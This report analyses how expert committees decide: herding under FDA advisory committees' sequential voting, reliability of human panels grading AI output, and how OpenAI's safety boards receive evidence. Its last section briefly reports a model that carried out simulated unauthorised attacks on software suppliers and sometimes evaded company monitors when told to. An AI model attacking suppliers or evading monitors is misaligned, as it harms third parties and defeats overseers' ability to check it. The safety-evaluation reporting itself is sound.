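The researchers also measured how broad each discussion was. Their software placed every word in a space of 100 dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together, and they calculated how widely the words in each transcript were scattered. The scatter in each dimension was about 3 per cent greater on average after the change, a small difference but too consistent to be chance. Members also shared the speaking time more equally, and the proportion of questions that mentioned a fellow member by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent.

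One explanation is that under the old rule, members who expected to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before voting had less reason to ask questions, much as students in the experiments let others pay for signals. When everyone votes at once, members can learn what their colleagues know only from the discussion beforehand.

Committees had broader discussions when their members came from more professions and when members had often served together before. There was weaker evidence that committees with a larger share of consumer representatives also had broader discussions. This supports having people from different backgrounds on a board, though a broader discussion is not necessarily more accurate.

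### How herding works and how to measure it

*Herding* means voting against one's own reading of the evidence because of how others have voted. It can be reasonable for each member but make the committee's decision less reliable. Suppose thirteen members each have a signal that is correct with probability 0.8, both answers are equally likely, and they vote in turn without discussion. If the first two vote yes, a third member with a signal for no should also vote yes, because two signals outweigh one. Every later member is in the same position, so the vote is 13 to 0 but reflects only two signals. A committee voting this way would be wrong 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent if all thirteen voted at once.

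Agreement alone does not prove herding, since members also agree when the evidence is clear. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) uses a statistical model to separate the two, drawing on 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. In the model, every question has a right answer that nobody can see. Members share a general expectation about the drug, and each also has a private signal. They vote yes if they think yes is likely enough to be right. Some members take earlier votes into account, and others ignore them.

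When members vote at the same time, they can't follow each other's votes, so the votes show how much they agree because of the evidence alone. When they vote in turn, the order of the votes helps distinguish this agreement from herding, because herding makes each vote depend on the ones before it, whereas clear evidence makes all the votes alike whatever the order.

Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of members took earlier votes into account, but that doing so changed only about 9 per cent of the votes cast in turn. The second figure can be much smaller because earlier votes don't change the vote of a member whose own evidence is strong or already supports the same choice.

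About 55 per cent of temporary members, whom the agency adds for a particular meeting, took earlier votes into account, compared with 38 per cent of regular members. The estimate for patient representatives was the lowest, at 32 per cent, though it is imprecise. Patient representatives also appear to have weaker evidence than regular members, so members who know less are not always more likely to follow earlier votes.

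However, the model ranks members as better informed if they often vote with the majority, so a patient representative who was right when most colleagues were wrong would count as poorly informed.

### Herding or better discussion?

The two studies disagree about why unanimity fell. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, herding raises the share of unanimous votes by 14 to 17 percentage points, which could account for most of the 19-point difference in their data. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* instead attributes 52.5 per cent of the fall to broader discussion. After the researchers adjust for breadth of discussion, the remaining effect of the voting rule is too small to distinguish from chance.

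That does not rule out herding, because the margin of error around the remaining effect includes both zero and an effect as large as the entire fall. Broad discussion also may not have caused members to disagree. A drug with several unrelated problems could lead a committee both to discuss more topics and to split its vote, whatever the voting rule.

Newham and Midjord's estimate has the opposite weakness. Their comparison works only if members' evidence was equally good under both rules. If discussions before 2007 were narrower, members may have agreed more because they had heard about fewer problems, and the estimate of herding could include some of this agreement. Members often gave reasons as they voted, so some who followed a colleague may have heard a good argument. Both causes probably played a part, but neither study reliably measures how much each contributed.

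Either would favour voting at the same time, so the choice between them matters mainly for what else a board should do. Hiding votes until everyone has cast one would be enough if herding were the only problem, but the chair also has to improve the discussion if members fail to ask one another enough questions.

### What a spoken yes could mean

The new rule also stopped members from qualifying their votes. Urfalino and Costa read the transcripts of 38 votes from the last two and a half years of the old system and found that some members who said yes were answering a different question from the one the FDA had asked.

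The clearest case is the February 2005 vote on Vioxx, which was officially 17 to 15 in favour of selling the drug. But four of the 17 had attached conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Without those four, the result would have been 13 to 15. At a 2006 meeting on whether the painkiller Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis, four members voted yes but only for short-term use. Another asked to answer yes for the short term and no for the long term, but voted no when the chair insisted on a single answer. Members with the same opinion were therefore counted on both sides of an 8 to 7 vote.

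Such answers rarely changed a result, mainly because most majorities were large. Of the 38 votes, only the one on Vioxx would have gone differently. Fifteen members in five meetings changed their votes after casting them, ten of them when one question went to a second vote. In the other four meetings, the changes followed a colleague's comments or renewed discussion. This fits the idea that members were responding to reasons as well as to votes, but a transcript cannot show whether a member silently changed their mind before their turn.

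Urfalino and Costa also compared these votes with 83 from the first years of the new system. Unanimity fell from 45 to 36 per cent, but the share of votes with at least a three-quarters majority hardly changed, going from 69 to 71 per cent. Newham and Midjord found that the average majority shrank only from 87 to 84 per cent. The new rule may therefore mainly have revealed one or two dissenters on committees that would have reached the same verdict anyway. The FDA can still learn from their objections, since it reads members' reasons as well as the vote count.

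Abstentions rose from 4 of 737 individual votes (0.5 per cent) to 51 of 1,236 (4.1 per cent). Some members who would once have given a qualified yes may have abstained instead. The rate is still far below what most of the laboratory experiments found among uninformed members. Few people are completely uninformed after a day of presentations, and specialists may also be reluctant to seem unable to decide when their abstentions go on the public record.

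### Seats and speaking order

Even when panel members vote at the same time, they can hear one another's opinions beforehand. *Can the Seating Arrangements of FDA's Advisory Panels Influence Voting Outcomes?* (Gaffney, 2013) describes a study by David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee of the panel that reviews heart and circulation devices. In meetings from 1997 to 2005 that did not end unanimously, members whose seats had them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority. This was true both when the panel voted in turn and when it voted at the same time, although the result for simultaneous votes was only just statistically significant.

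Herding does not explain this pattern, because members who copied earlier votes would be in the majority more often when they voted late. Perhaps the first speakers set the terms of the debate, and members with other concerns then struggle to win support. But Newham and Midjord, who studied far more votes from many committees, found no clear link between a member's place in the voting order and whether they sided with the majority of votes already cast. The evidence on seating is therefore weak. Still, drawing the speaking order at random would take a chair almost no effort and would prevent the same people from always going first.

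### Whether the recommendations became more accurate

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* tests whether disagreement leads to better advice, using 215 new drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA then approved. The researchers counted a recommendation as an error if the drug later left the market because it was unsafe or did not work, or if the FDA added or strengthened a boxed warning, the most serious warning a drug's label can carry.

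| Later event | Members voted in turn | Members voted at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| New boxed warning, if the drug had none at approval | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning, if the drug already had one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

All three rates fell. The fall in new warnings is much too large to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker for drugs leaving the market. Only eleven did, and if the voting rule made no difference, six or more of them would still come from the earlier group about one time in ten.

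Newer drugs have also had less time for problems to emerge. When the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between meetings, only the fall in new warnings was statistically significant. They estimate that the rate of new warnings fell by about 94 per cent, which is hard to believe because it comes from 20 warnings and a model with many other variables. They also estimate that stronger warnings became more common after the change, but that estimate is very uncertain.

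Part of the improvement may reflect when the FDA issued its warnings. About 39 per cent of the earlier drugs had a boxed warning from the start, compared with 53 per cent of the later ones. Committees may have become better at spotting risks before approval, or the agency may have become more willing to issue a warning. The timing of warnings cannot explain the whole change, because the share of all drugs that later received a new or stronger warning fell from 29 to 14 per cent.

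Some later warnings concern rare side effects that appear only when many more people take the drug, so discussion could not have revealed them. Later warnings therefore work best as a measure for comparing two groups of drugs, if such side effects were about equally common in both.

The measure also misses wrong rejections, because rejected drugs rarely reach the market. A committee that turned down every drug with any hint of danger would therefore have an excellent safety record. Committees recommended 67 per cent of drugs before the change and 72 per cent after it, which is some evidence that they did not become more cautious. But companies may have brought better drugs, so these rates cannot show whether wrong rejections became more or less common.

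### What else changed around 2007

All the committees switched at once, so none kept the old rule for comparison. Much else changed around 2007 that could have produced some of the same effects. The Vioxx controversy had led critics to accuse the FDA of being too close to the drug industry. Urfalino and Costa note that the agency also tightened its rules on members' financial ties, while a new federal law on the FDA's powers and funding was being drafted.

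Several checks make these explanations for the changes in discussion and unanimity less likely. The results held when the researchers used only the three years on either side of the switch, compared meetings with the same chair, or looked at committees on which at least three quarters of members had served under both rules. They also held when the researchers excluded the 23 meetings at which members voted by raising their hands, since some could have glimpsed a colleague's vote. The stricter rules on financial ties can't easily explain the broader discussions either, because committees whose members had larger ties tended to discuss more topics.

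The drugs' safety record is harder to attribute to the voting rule. After Vioxx, companies and FDA staff had strong reasons to look more closely for side effects, and any drug that failed their scrutiny would not have been among the 215. The study is good evidence that committees talked and voted differently after 2007, moderate evidence that the drugs they recommended turned out safer, and weak evidence that the new rule was the reason.

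### Estimating how often committees are right

One study, *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024), also tries to cover rejected products, using meetings from 2007 to 2020. Canen and Iaryczower trained software on members' explanations of their votes to identify which statements count for or against a product. They then used it to score the answers that company and FDA presenters gave to members' questions. From these scores and the votes, they estimated how good each committee's evidence was and how its members weighed a wrong approval against a wrong rejection.

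Canen and Iaryczower estimate that seven of the fifteen committees make the right recommendation more than 80 per cent of the time, and four do so less than half the time. The weakest four are very good at judging either good products or bad ones, but poor at judging the other kind. For example, a committee might approve nearly all the good products but also many of the bad ones. Canen and Iaryczower attribute this almost entirely to how members weigh approving a bad product against rejecting a good one, rather than to poor information.

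Newham and Midjord also found that members differed in how cautious they were. The average member voted yes only when they thought yes was at least 58 per cent likely to be right. The threshold was 67 per cent for consumer representatives and 49 per cent for patient representatives, so the two can vote differently without either being misinformed.

In Canen and Iaryczower's simulations, cutting the time for deliberation generally made recommendations much less accurate. Replacing members with government scientists or researchers from leading institutions did not reliably help, which suggests that a board can't solve its problems simply by appointing people with better credentials.

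These accuracy figures are estimates from a model, not counts of real mistakes, because nobody knows whether the rejected products should have been approved. They depend on the assumption that presenters' answers, taken together, point towards the truth. The model also assumes that members learn only from what presenters say in public, so it cannot measure what a committee gains when a statistician notices a flaw everyone else missed.

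### Preparation and expertise

Simultaneous voting cannot help members who arrive unprepared. Zuckerman writes that some seem not to have read most of the papers, and that many of the doctors have a limited understanding of statistics. A senior official similarly told reporters in 2026 that panelists "do not do their homework" (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). The official spoke anonymously and was defending the agency's decision to hold fewer meetings. Zuckerman's criticism is more convincing because Zuckerman wants the meetings to continue, but neither says how many members are unprepared.

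Members themselves mostly blame the process. Thirty current and former members gave interviews in 2024 for the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, and 87 per cent gave voting the highest rating for importance. The Federation's *Policy Entrepreneurship for Regulation, Delivery, and Evaluation of Medical Products* (2025) reports their complaints that new members received no training, that there was too little time to deliberate, and that members could not always ask the FDA for clarification. It also recommends that every committee have standing areas of expertise. Commenters asked the FDA for biostatisticians who know the kind of trial under discussion.

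Temporary members may find the lack of training hardest, because a specialist can know a disease well and still be unsure how strong the evidence for a drug has to be. In a survey of members, 3D Communications' *FDA's Use of Advisory Committees* (2024), one respondent worried about voting without standing members' experience. That fits Newham and Midjord's finding that temporary members were more likely to take earlier votes into account.

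Members who vote at the same time still face pressure from the audience, because the FDA publishes every vote. Many members have told Zuckerman that they supported a drug of doubtful benefit because they did not want to seem indifferent to patients who had spoken. Zuckerman also heard one member say, "I certainly would not want my mother to take it", before voting in favour. A secret ballot might relieve this pressure, but Urfalino and Costa found that neither the FDA nor its critics had seriously considered one. The FDA and its critics both want the public to be able to link each member's vote to their reasons and financial ties.

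Simultaneous voting also does not protect a committee from a mistake in its briefing papers. The consumer group CSPI (2024) objected that the FDA and companies had begun to write some of these papers jointly, as they did for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Members then cannot compare two independent accounts. The committee clearly opposed aducanumab anyway, though the FDA approved it. Members can evidently resist a jointly written document, but one case does not show how often they do.

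### Fewer committees and hand-picked panels

The FDA now consults its committees much less than it used to. They reviewed 55 per cent of the drugs it approved in 2010 but only 6 per cent of those it approved in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Lawrence reports that the number of meetings fell from 38 in 2024 to 14 in 2025, under Commissioner Marty Makary.

Makary preferred what the agency called expert panels. Zuckerman describes two-hour events at which eight to twelve people chosen by the FDA each spoke for a few minutes. The public received no written evidence and could not ask questions. Most speakers seemed to share the commissioner's opinion. After one such panel recommended removing boxed warnings from hormone treatments for menopause, health officials announced in November 2025 that they would remove them. The recommendation may have been right, but the panel's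 agreement was weak evidence for it, because when an organiser picks people who already hold a view, their agreement mainly reflects that selection.

Drug advisory committees resumed meeting on 30 April 2026 after a nine-month gap. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that members voted 6 to 3 against one cancer drug and 7 to 1 for another. Makary left in May, and the new leadership scheduled more meetings, including July meetings on deramiocel and RP1.

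The committee that reviewed deramiocel and RP1 had only four standing members shortly beforehand, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*, so most of the twelve people who voted on deramiocel were probably temporary. They had to follow a dispute between the company and the FDA about which statistical plan and measure of success to use, as BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA's return to reliability* recounts. A member with little statistical training would have had trouble judging that dispute, whether members voted at the same time or in turn. The FDA approved RP1 in August, in line with the committee's advice.

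The July votes on peptides show another limit of the voting rule. Narrow majorities backed four products despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). Secret or simultaneous votes can stop members from following one another, but they don't change the result if enough members arrive with the same preference.

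Who chooses the members may therefore matter more than how they vote. Three agency officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, which career staff used to do. In September 2026 the agency began a nationwide search for more members. FDA (2026) asks scientific nominees to show relevant expertise and be able to interpret complex technical information, and it expects consumer representatives to be able to analyse technical data too. These requirements could reduce the number of uninformed members if the people making the appointments weigh them more heavily than a nominee's known opinions.

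## Human panels that grade AI output

People who grade AI output usually work alone and on many small cases, so an organisation can hire far more of them than could serve on a committee. It often has to choose between a few experts and a larger number of people who know less. In the most detailed comparison, a large junior panel did about as well as a small expert one, but neither did well.

### How a grading panel works

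In a *blind comparison*, graders rank two or more pieces of work without knowing who made them. With a *scoring guide*, or rubric, they check one piece of work against written criteria. Two or more people usually judge each item separately. The organisation then averages their scores, takes the majority verdict, or uses *adjudication*, in which another grader settles any disagreement.

The way a panel combines its grades can change the result. Suppose three graders score an answer 7, 6 and 1 out of 7, and the pass mark is 5. The answer passes by a majority vote of two to one, but fails if the scores are averaged, because the average is 4.7. A careless or uninformed grader who gives extreme scores has more influence on an average than on a majority vote.

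### How far GDPval's experts agreed

In GDPval, graders compared models' work with professionals' work without knowing which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the tasks, and other people from the same occupations to grade the work. Each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which made nine comparisons per task for each model.

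A grader's verdict scored 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie paired with a preference counted as half an agreement. The agreement rate was 70.8 per cent between experts and 65.7 per cent between the experts and the automated grader, which was built on GPT-5.

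Two people who chose at random and never declared a tie would agree 50 per cent of the time. If they gave each of the three verdicts equally often, they would agree 56 per cent of the time, because of the half credit. The experts agreed clearly more often than that, but they still often disagreed about work in their own occupation.

Without an answer key, nobody can check how often the graders were right. But suppose that each comparison had a right answer, that nobody declared ties, that the experts were equally competent, and that all the graders made independent errors. Agreement of 70.8 per cent would then mean that each expert was right 82 per cent of the time and a majority of three 92 per cent. The automated grader would be right 74 per cent of the time, so a gap of 5 points in agreement would correspond to a gap of 8 points in accuracy. If the experts all tended to favour polished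 formatting regardless of quality, their accuracy could be much lower at the same rate of agreement.

Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work graders could more easily distinguish from a professional's. It is probably lowest when the model's work and the professional's are about equally good, which is also when an organisation most needs a reliable verdict.

### From near-perfect agreement to almost none

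Graders agree almost perfectly when they can check an answer. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people marked 400 short AI answers right or wrong, with a kappa of 0.95 overall and 0.85 on the type of question where they agreed least.

Quality is harder to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from AI. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 on endorsement. A single overall agreement figure would have hidden this difference.

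A written standard seems to help. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how the company Forum AI interviewed senior experts about what makes a good AI answer on news and politics, and turned their reasoning into rules. Two other experts then applied the rules without seeing each other's verdicts:

| What the experts judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
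|---|---|
| Type of each source that the AI cited (six categories) | 0.83 |
| Whether the AI's answer was neutral | 0.72 |
| Whether a state controlled the source | 0.69 |
| Which way an answer that was not neutral leaned | 0.65 |

The company had set 0.67 as the minimum, so the experts fell just short on political lean even with a standard.

Graders without a common standard can be much further apart. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, asked three people who had graded business school cases to write their own scoring guides and grade the same ten AI answers. Only 46.7 per cent of the pairs of scores were within 10 percentage points of each other. For one case, the scores ran from 0 to 100 per cent. The guides averaged about eleven criteria, and two people's guides for the same question typically differed in length by three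 or four criteria.

These studies can't show how much of the difference the written standard explains, because identifying the type of source an AI has cited is easier than grading a business analysis. A standard also produces agreement whether or not it is sound. Under Forum AI's rules, a broadcaster with state funding but editorial independence, such as the BBC, is not state-controlled. Two experts who follow that rule will agree about the BBC even if the rule is wrong. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that a different panel might have set different standards.

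### A strict clinician and a lenient one

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the physician Afrasyab tested how AI models respond when a user leaves out important details. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message from medical conversations and collected the models' replies. Two independent clinicians judged 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. A reply passed if it recognised that information was missing, for instance by asking a question, and failed if it gave a confident answer anyway.

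The clinicians agreed on 74 per cent of the replies, with a kappa of 0.47. One passed 52 per cent and the other 70 per cent. These figures are enough to work out how the verdicts were distributed:

| | Lenient clinician passed | Lenient clinician failed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict clinician passed | 24 | 2 |
| Strict clinician failed | 11 | 13 |

Eleven of the 13 disagreements went the same way. Carelessness would have produced disagreements in both directions, so the clinicians probably had different ideas of how much caution a reply needs. Adding more graders would not settle which of them was right. The Dawid-Skene method can estimate how lenient each grader is compared with the others, but not how much caution patients need.

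Afrasyab was the third grader, which made a majority vote possible. The published agreement rates imply that Afrasyab agreed with the two clinicians whenever they agreed with each other. When they disagreed, on 13 replies, Afrasyab sided with the stricter clinician on ten and the more lenient clinician on the other three. The majority verdict therefore matched Afrasyab's on all 50 replies. Afrasyab disclosed the conflict of interest and gave more weight to comparisons with each independent clinician. But someone who saw only "majority of three physicians" could easily have thought that all three had equal influence on the verdict.

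### What averaging many graders achieves

Averaging graders' scores makes the result more consistent, even when individual graders hardly agree. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored AI business advice. The average correlation between two experts' scores was only 0.16. By the standard formula for pooled scores, the average of all 16 would correlate at about 0.75 with the average of 16 similar experts.

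The study found that an AI grader matched the experts' average better than the experts matched one another. This comparison can make the AI grader look better than it is, because an average contains less random error than any one person's scores and is therefore easier to match. A seventeenth expert of similar ability would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 16, more than twice the 0.16 between individual experts. A fair test would compare how well the AI grader and an extra expert each match the average.

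A panel's scores can also be consistent but wrong. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a panel of twelve people with a panel of six AI models. Across all tasks combined, each panel's pooled scores were highly reliable, but the two panels agreed less with each other. At least one panel must therefore have been reliably measuring something other than what it was meant to measure.

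### Senior experts against junior researchers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, compared how expert and junior panels graded 120 short research pitches. Each pitch gave the question and theory of a recent management paper but not its methods, results, authors or journal. People, not AI, had written the papers, but the task resembles grading AI research ideas. Graders put each pitch into one of four quality tiers. The correct answer was the tier of the journal that had published the paper, according to the researchers' own ranking of 19 journals. Each tier had 30 pitches, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

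The experts were journal editors and members of editorial boards. The juniors were mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

| | Experts | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | 48 | 174 |
| Average ratings per pitch | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Accuracy of one grader | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Pitches with a tied vote | 31 | 17 |
| Majority right, leaving out ties | 41.6% | 40.8% |
| Majority right, as a share of all 120 pitches | 31% | 35% |
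| Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two graders) | 0.047 | 0.032 |

The junior and expert majorities look equally accurate when ties are left out, but the juniors had more than six times as many ratings per pitch. When Gong and colleagues repeatedly drew junior panels of the same size as the expert ones, the junior majority was right only 36.1 per cent of the time. They describe this as indistinguishable from the experts' accuracy. With only 89 untied pitches, the expert figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the gap could be chance. But the study was too small to detect a modest difference, so it does not show that the two groups are equally good.

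Leaving out ties also makes small panels look more accurate than they are. Suppose three juniors each have a 31.7 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong tiers. They will choose three different tiers 37 per cent of the time. If the organisation ignores those pitches, the panel is right on 38 per cent of the rest. If it must judge every pitch and breaks ties at random, the panel is right on only 34 per cent, hardly better than one junior. The experts tied on a quarter of the pitches and the juniors on a seventh, so the two headline figures also cover different sets of pitches.

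The graders could have known something despite their very low kappas. Two people who are each right 36.2 per cent of the time, with independent and evenly spread errors, would choose the same tier 26.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.02. When the measure counted near misses as partial agreement, the experts' agreement rose to an alpha of 0.31, so they shared a rough sense of which pitches were better.

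The journal's tier is also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, because a strong idea can end up in a weaker journal if the study was badly done, which graders couldn't see. But small language models trained on where earlier papers had appeared identified the correct tier for up to 59.2 per cent of the pitches, so the text contained more clues to the tier than either human panel used.

On these figures, a panel should count its juniors' votes. If there are four possible answers and errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones, the best weight for a vote is log(3p/(1 − p)), where p is the grader's accuracy. An expert's vote then has a weight of 0.53 and a junior's 0.33, so two juniors who agree should outvote one expert who disagrees. Gong and colleagues did not test mixed panels, and the calculation again assumes independent errors.

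Asking people about their expertise would do little to identify better graders. Neither career stage nor familiarity with the topic predicted which experts were right, and confidence barely predicted accuracy in either group. Effort may be a better guide. The juniors whom Gong and colleagues excluded for spending less than a minute per pitch on average were right 25.3 per cent of the time, about as often as someone guessing.

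One expert placed all eight of their pitches correctly. If every expert had the average accuracy, a perfect record would occur by chance in only about one panel in 70. That expert may have been unusually good or recognised some of the papers. An organisation with an answer key could find such experts by testing them on more items.

### Experts and non-experts on AI medical research

In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared how experts and non-experts scored real AI output. Six AI models planned a study to predict which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. They worked with or without a package of medical research instructions and tools from the researchers' own company. Two experts scored each of the 21 outputs, as did two of four reviewers with a biomedical background who did not specialise in the topic. The graders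 didn't know which outputs had used the package.

On a seven-point scale, experts rated the outputs made with the package 0.39 points higher on average, and non-experts rated them 0.26 points higher. Either difference could be due to chance. The two groups disagreed about particular models. Non-experts rated the work of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, 1.68 points higher with the package, but experts saw no improvement. Yao and colleagues suggest that the package made Kimi's work clearer and better organised without fixing problems that only specialists would notice.

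That is plausible, but the study is weak evidence about which group judged better, because it compared only three outputs and the experts were not a reliable standard. On a coefficient that is 1 for identical scores and about 0 for unrelated ones, agreement on overall quality was −0.15 among the experts and 0.11 among the non-experts.

### When grader noise exceeds the difference between systems

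The two experts' scores for the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39 points between the two kinds of output. But the number of outputs matters as well, because random errors partly cancel in an average. Suppose one system really is 0.39 points better, two graders score every output, and their errors are random and as large as those of Yao and colleagues' experts:

| Outputs from each system | Chance that the worse system scores higher |
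|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 16 | 0.4% |

With the study's 9 and 12 outputs, grader noise alone gives a margin of error of about 0.36 points, nearly as large as the difference. The table also leaves out how much each system's outputs vary in quality, so a real comparison would need more outputs.

Smaller differences between models take far more grading to detect. Patel and colleagues' two best models were 1.2 percentage points apart over 615 questions, all scored by one automated grader. If people as inconsistent as their three graders had scored ten answers from each model, with different people grading each, the worse model would have come out ahead about four times in ten.

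Grading more outputs does not remove consistent differences between graders. If Afrasyab's strict clinician had graded one model and the lenient clinician another, two equally cautious models could have appeared 18 points apart, however many replies each clinician had read. Having every grader judge both systems, as in blind comparison, avoids this problem but does not remove a preference that all the graders share, such as a liking for long answers.

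### Adjudication and discussion

Adjudication turns disagreement into a single verdict, but accuracy rises only if the adjudicator is right about the disputed items. Suppose two graders each have a competence of 0.8. With independent errors, they are both right on 64 per cent of items, both wrong on 4 per cent, and disagree on 32 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 72, 12 and 16 per cent. The final accuracy depends on how often disputes end with the right answer:

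| Disputes settled correctly | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss, or whoever insists more) | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 80% (a third grader as good as the others) | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 95% (a senior expert) | 94.4% | 87.2% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 88.0% |

The graders with correlated errors initially agree on 84 per cent of items, compared with 68 per cent for the independent graders, but they usually end up less accurate. An adjudicator who sees only disputes never sees the items that both graders got wrong. In the independent case, an adjudicator who is right more than 94 per cent of the time would be more accurate grading everything alone, though this would take them about three times as long. Disputed items are also likely to be harder than average, so these figures may be too optimistic.

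At Forum AI, a senior expert settles each disagreement. If the same kind of dispute recurs, the company revises the rule or the rating scale. When experts disagree for reasons that seem deep and legitimate, a larger group considers the item and takes a majority vote if it can't agree. Revising an unclear rule could also improve verdicts on later items, including those that never reach the senior expert. Goldfarb and colleagues did not test whether any of these steps made the labels more accurate. They note that a single final label hides real ambiguity, which they plan to preserve in future work.

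Graders can instead settle disputes by discussion. The table applies here too, because if the more stubborn grader wins regardless of the evidence, agreement rises to 100 per cent and accuracy stays at 80. But discussion can also correct a verdict both graders agreed on, as in a hidden profile, because each may have noticed things the other missed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that only 3.1 per cent of criticisms overlapped between two human reviewers of the same scientific paper. Graders should still record separate verdicts first, since the radiologists who read X-rays together found fewer cancers than those who read them apart.

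A panel's verdict can also depend heavily on who was on it. Kim and colleagues recount two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, a disagreement that one committee's list alone would not have revealed.

To find mistakes that its graders share, an organisation has to check some items on which they agreed. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), experts verified labels that people and AI models had given to messages, without knowing where each label came from. People's labels overlapped more with one another (0.52, where 1 means identical labels) than with the models' labels (0.30). That gap alone could not show whose labels were wrong. A blind check can provide better evidence if the checkers don't share the original graders' mistakes.

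## Safety review boards: what reaches them and how they decide

Graders of AI output see the work they judge, but members of a safety board mostly read what other people have written about a model, a virus or a clinical study. If those people leave out a danger, it cannot affect anyone's vote. Suppose testers notice a dangerous flaw nine times in ten, the report's writers mention it nine times in ten, and the person who briefs the board passes it on nine times in ten. The board will hear of only 73 per cent of such flaws, however expert its members are.

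### OpenAI's two safety bodies

OpenAI has two safety boards. The Safety Advisory Group consists of what OpenAI calls "internal safety leaders" from several teams. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

| | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | OpenAI staff | Part-time directors of the Foundation |
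| Main evidence | Staff reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | Briefings from company leaders and safety staff |
| Power over a release | Recommends | Can delay or stop it |

The chief executive or a delegate decides between these two stages and can do so without the advisory group, so its members cannot block a release by withholding advice.

OpenAI created its safety committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member. He left that September, and OpenAI then made it an independent oversight committee with power to delay releases, according to Peters's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and a former general counsel of Sony. The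 committee still had four members in November 2025, according to the Star's *Who is Zico Kolter?* (2025). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had advised the US government's AI testing centre, joined them in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

A former intelligence chief on such a committee may know more than any professor about how a foreign state would steal a model, but probably has to rely on others to judge whether a test measured what it was meant to measure.

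According to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*, Kolter and Christiano are also the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who are not directors of the company. The other nine have duties to both the Foundation's charitable mission and a business that earns money from releases. This gives outsiders a reason to want evidence that those directors are unbiased, though it does not prove bias.

### Who prepares the evidence

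Under the Preparedness Framework, every new frontier model goes through a set of automated tests. Staff send the advisory group a report of the results and anything that might affect their interpretation. The group can then either decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model.

If a model crosses a threshold, the group gets a second report. OpenAI requires it to cover each way severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well they work, the remaining risk and any notable limits of the information. Stating those limits is a sensible protection against false confidence, but only if the report's writers know what they have missed. Otherwise someone in the group has to know enough to notice the gap and ask for more tests.

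OpenAI (2023) set up a dedicated Preparedness team to run the tests. In 2026 the company dissolved that team and moved its work to other groups, according to Goryachev (2026), *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, a blog post that relays a *Financial Times* report. The new arrangement could be as good as the old one, but where OpenAI placed the testers matters to anyone who relies on their findings, because testers who answer to product managers would have more reason to play down bad results.

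Different testers can give a board different impressions of the same model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be correct, since a model can behave better on ordinary tasks and worse in a rare, tempting situation. A board that saw only one of these results would have incomplete evidence about the model's safety.

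OpenAI disclosed in the same overview that the new model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. The advisory group presumably had this evidence too, though the overview does not describe the group's review.

### What the board above may not hear

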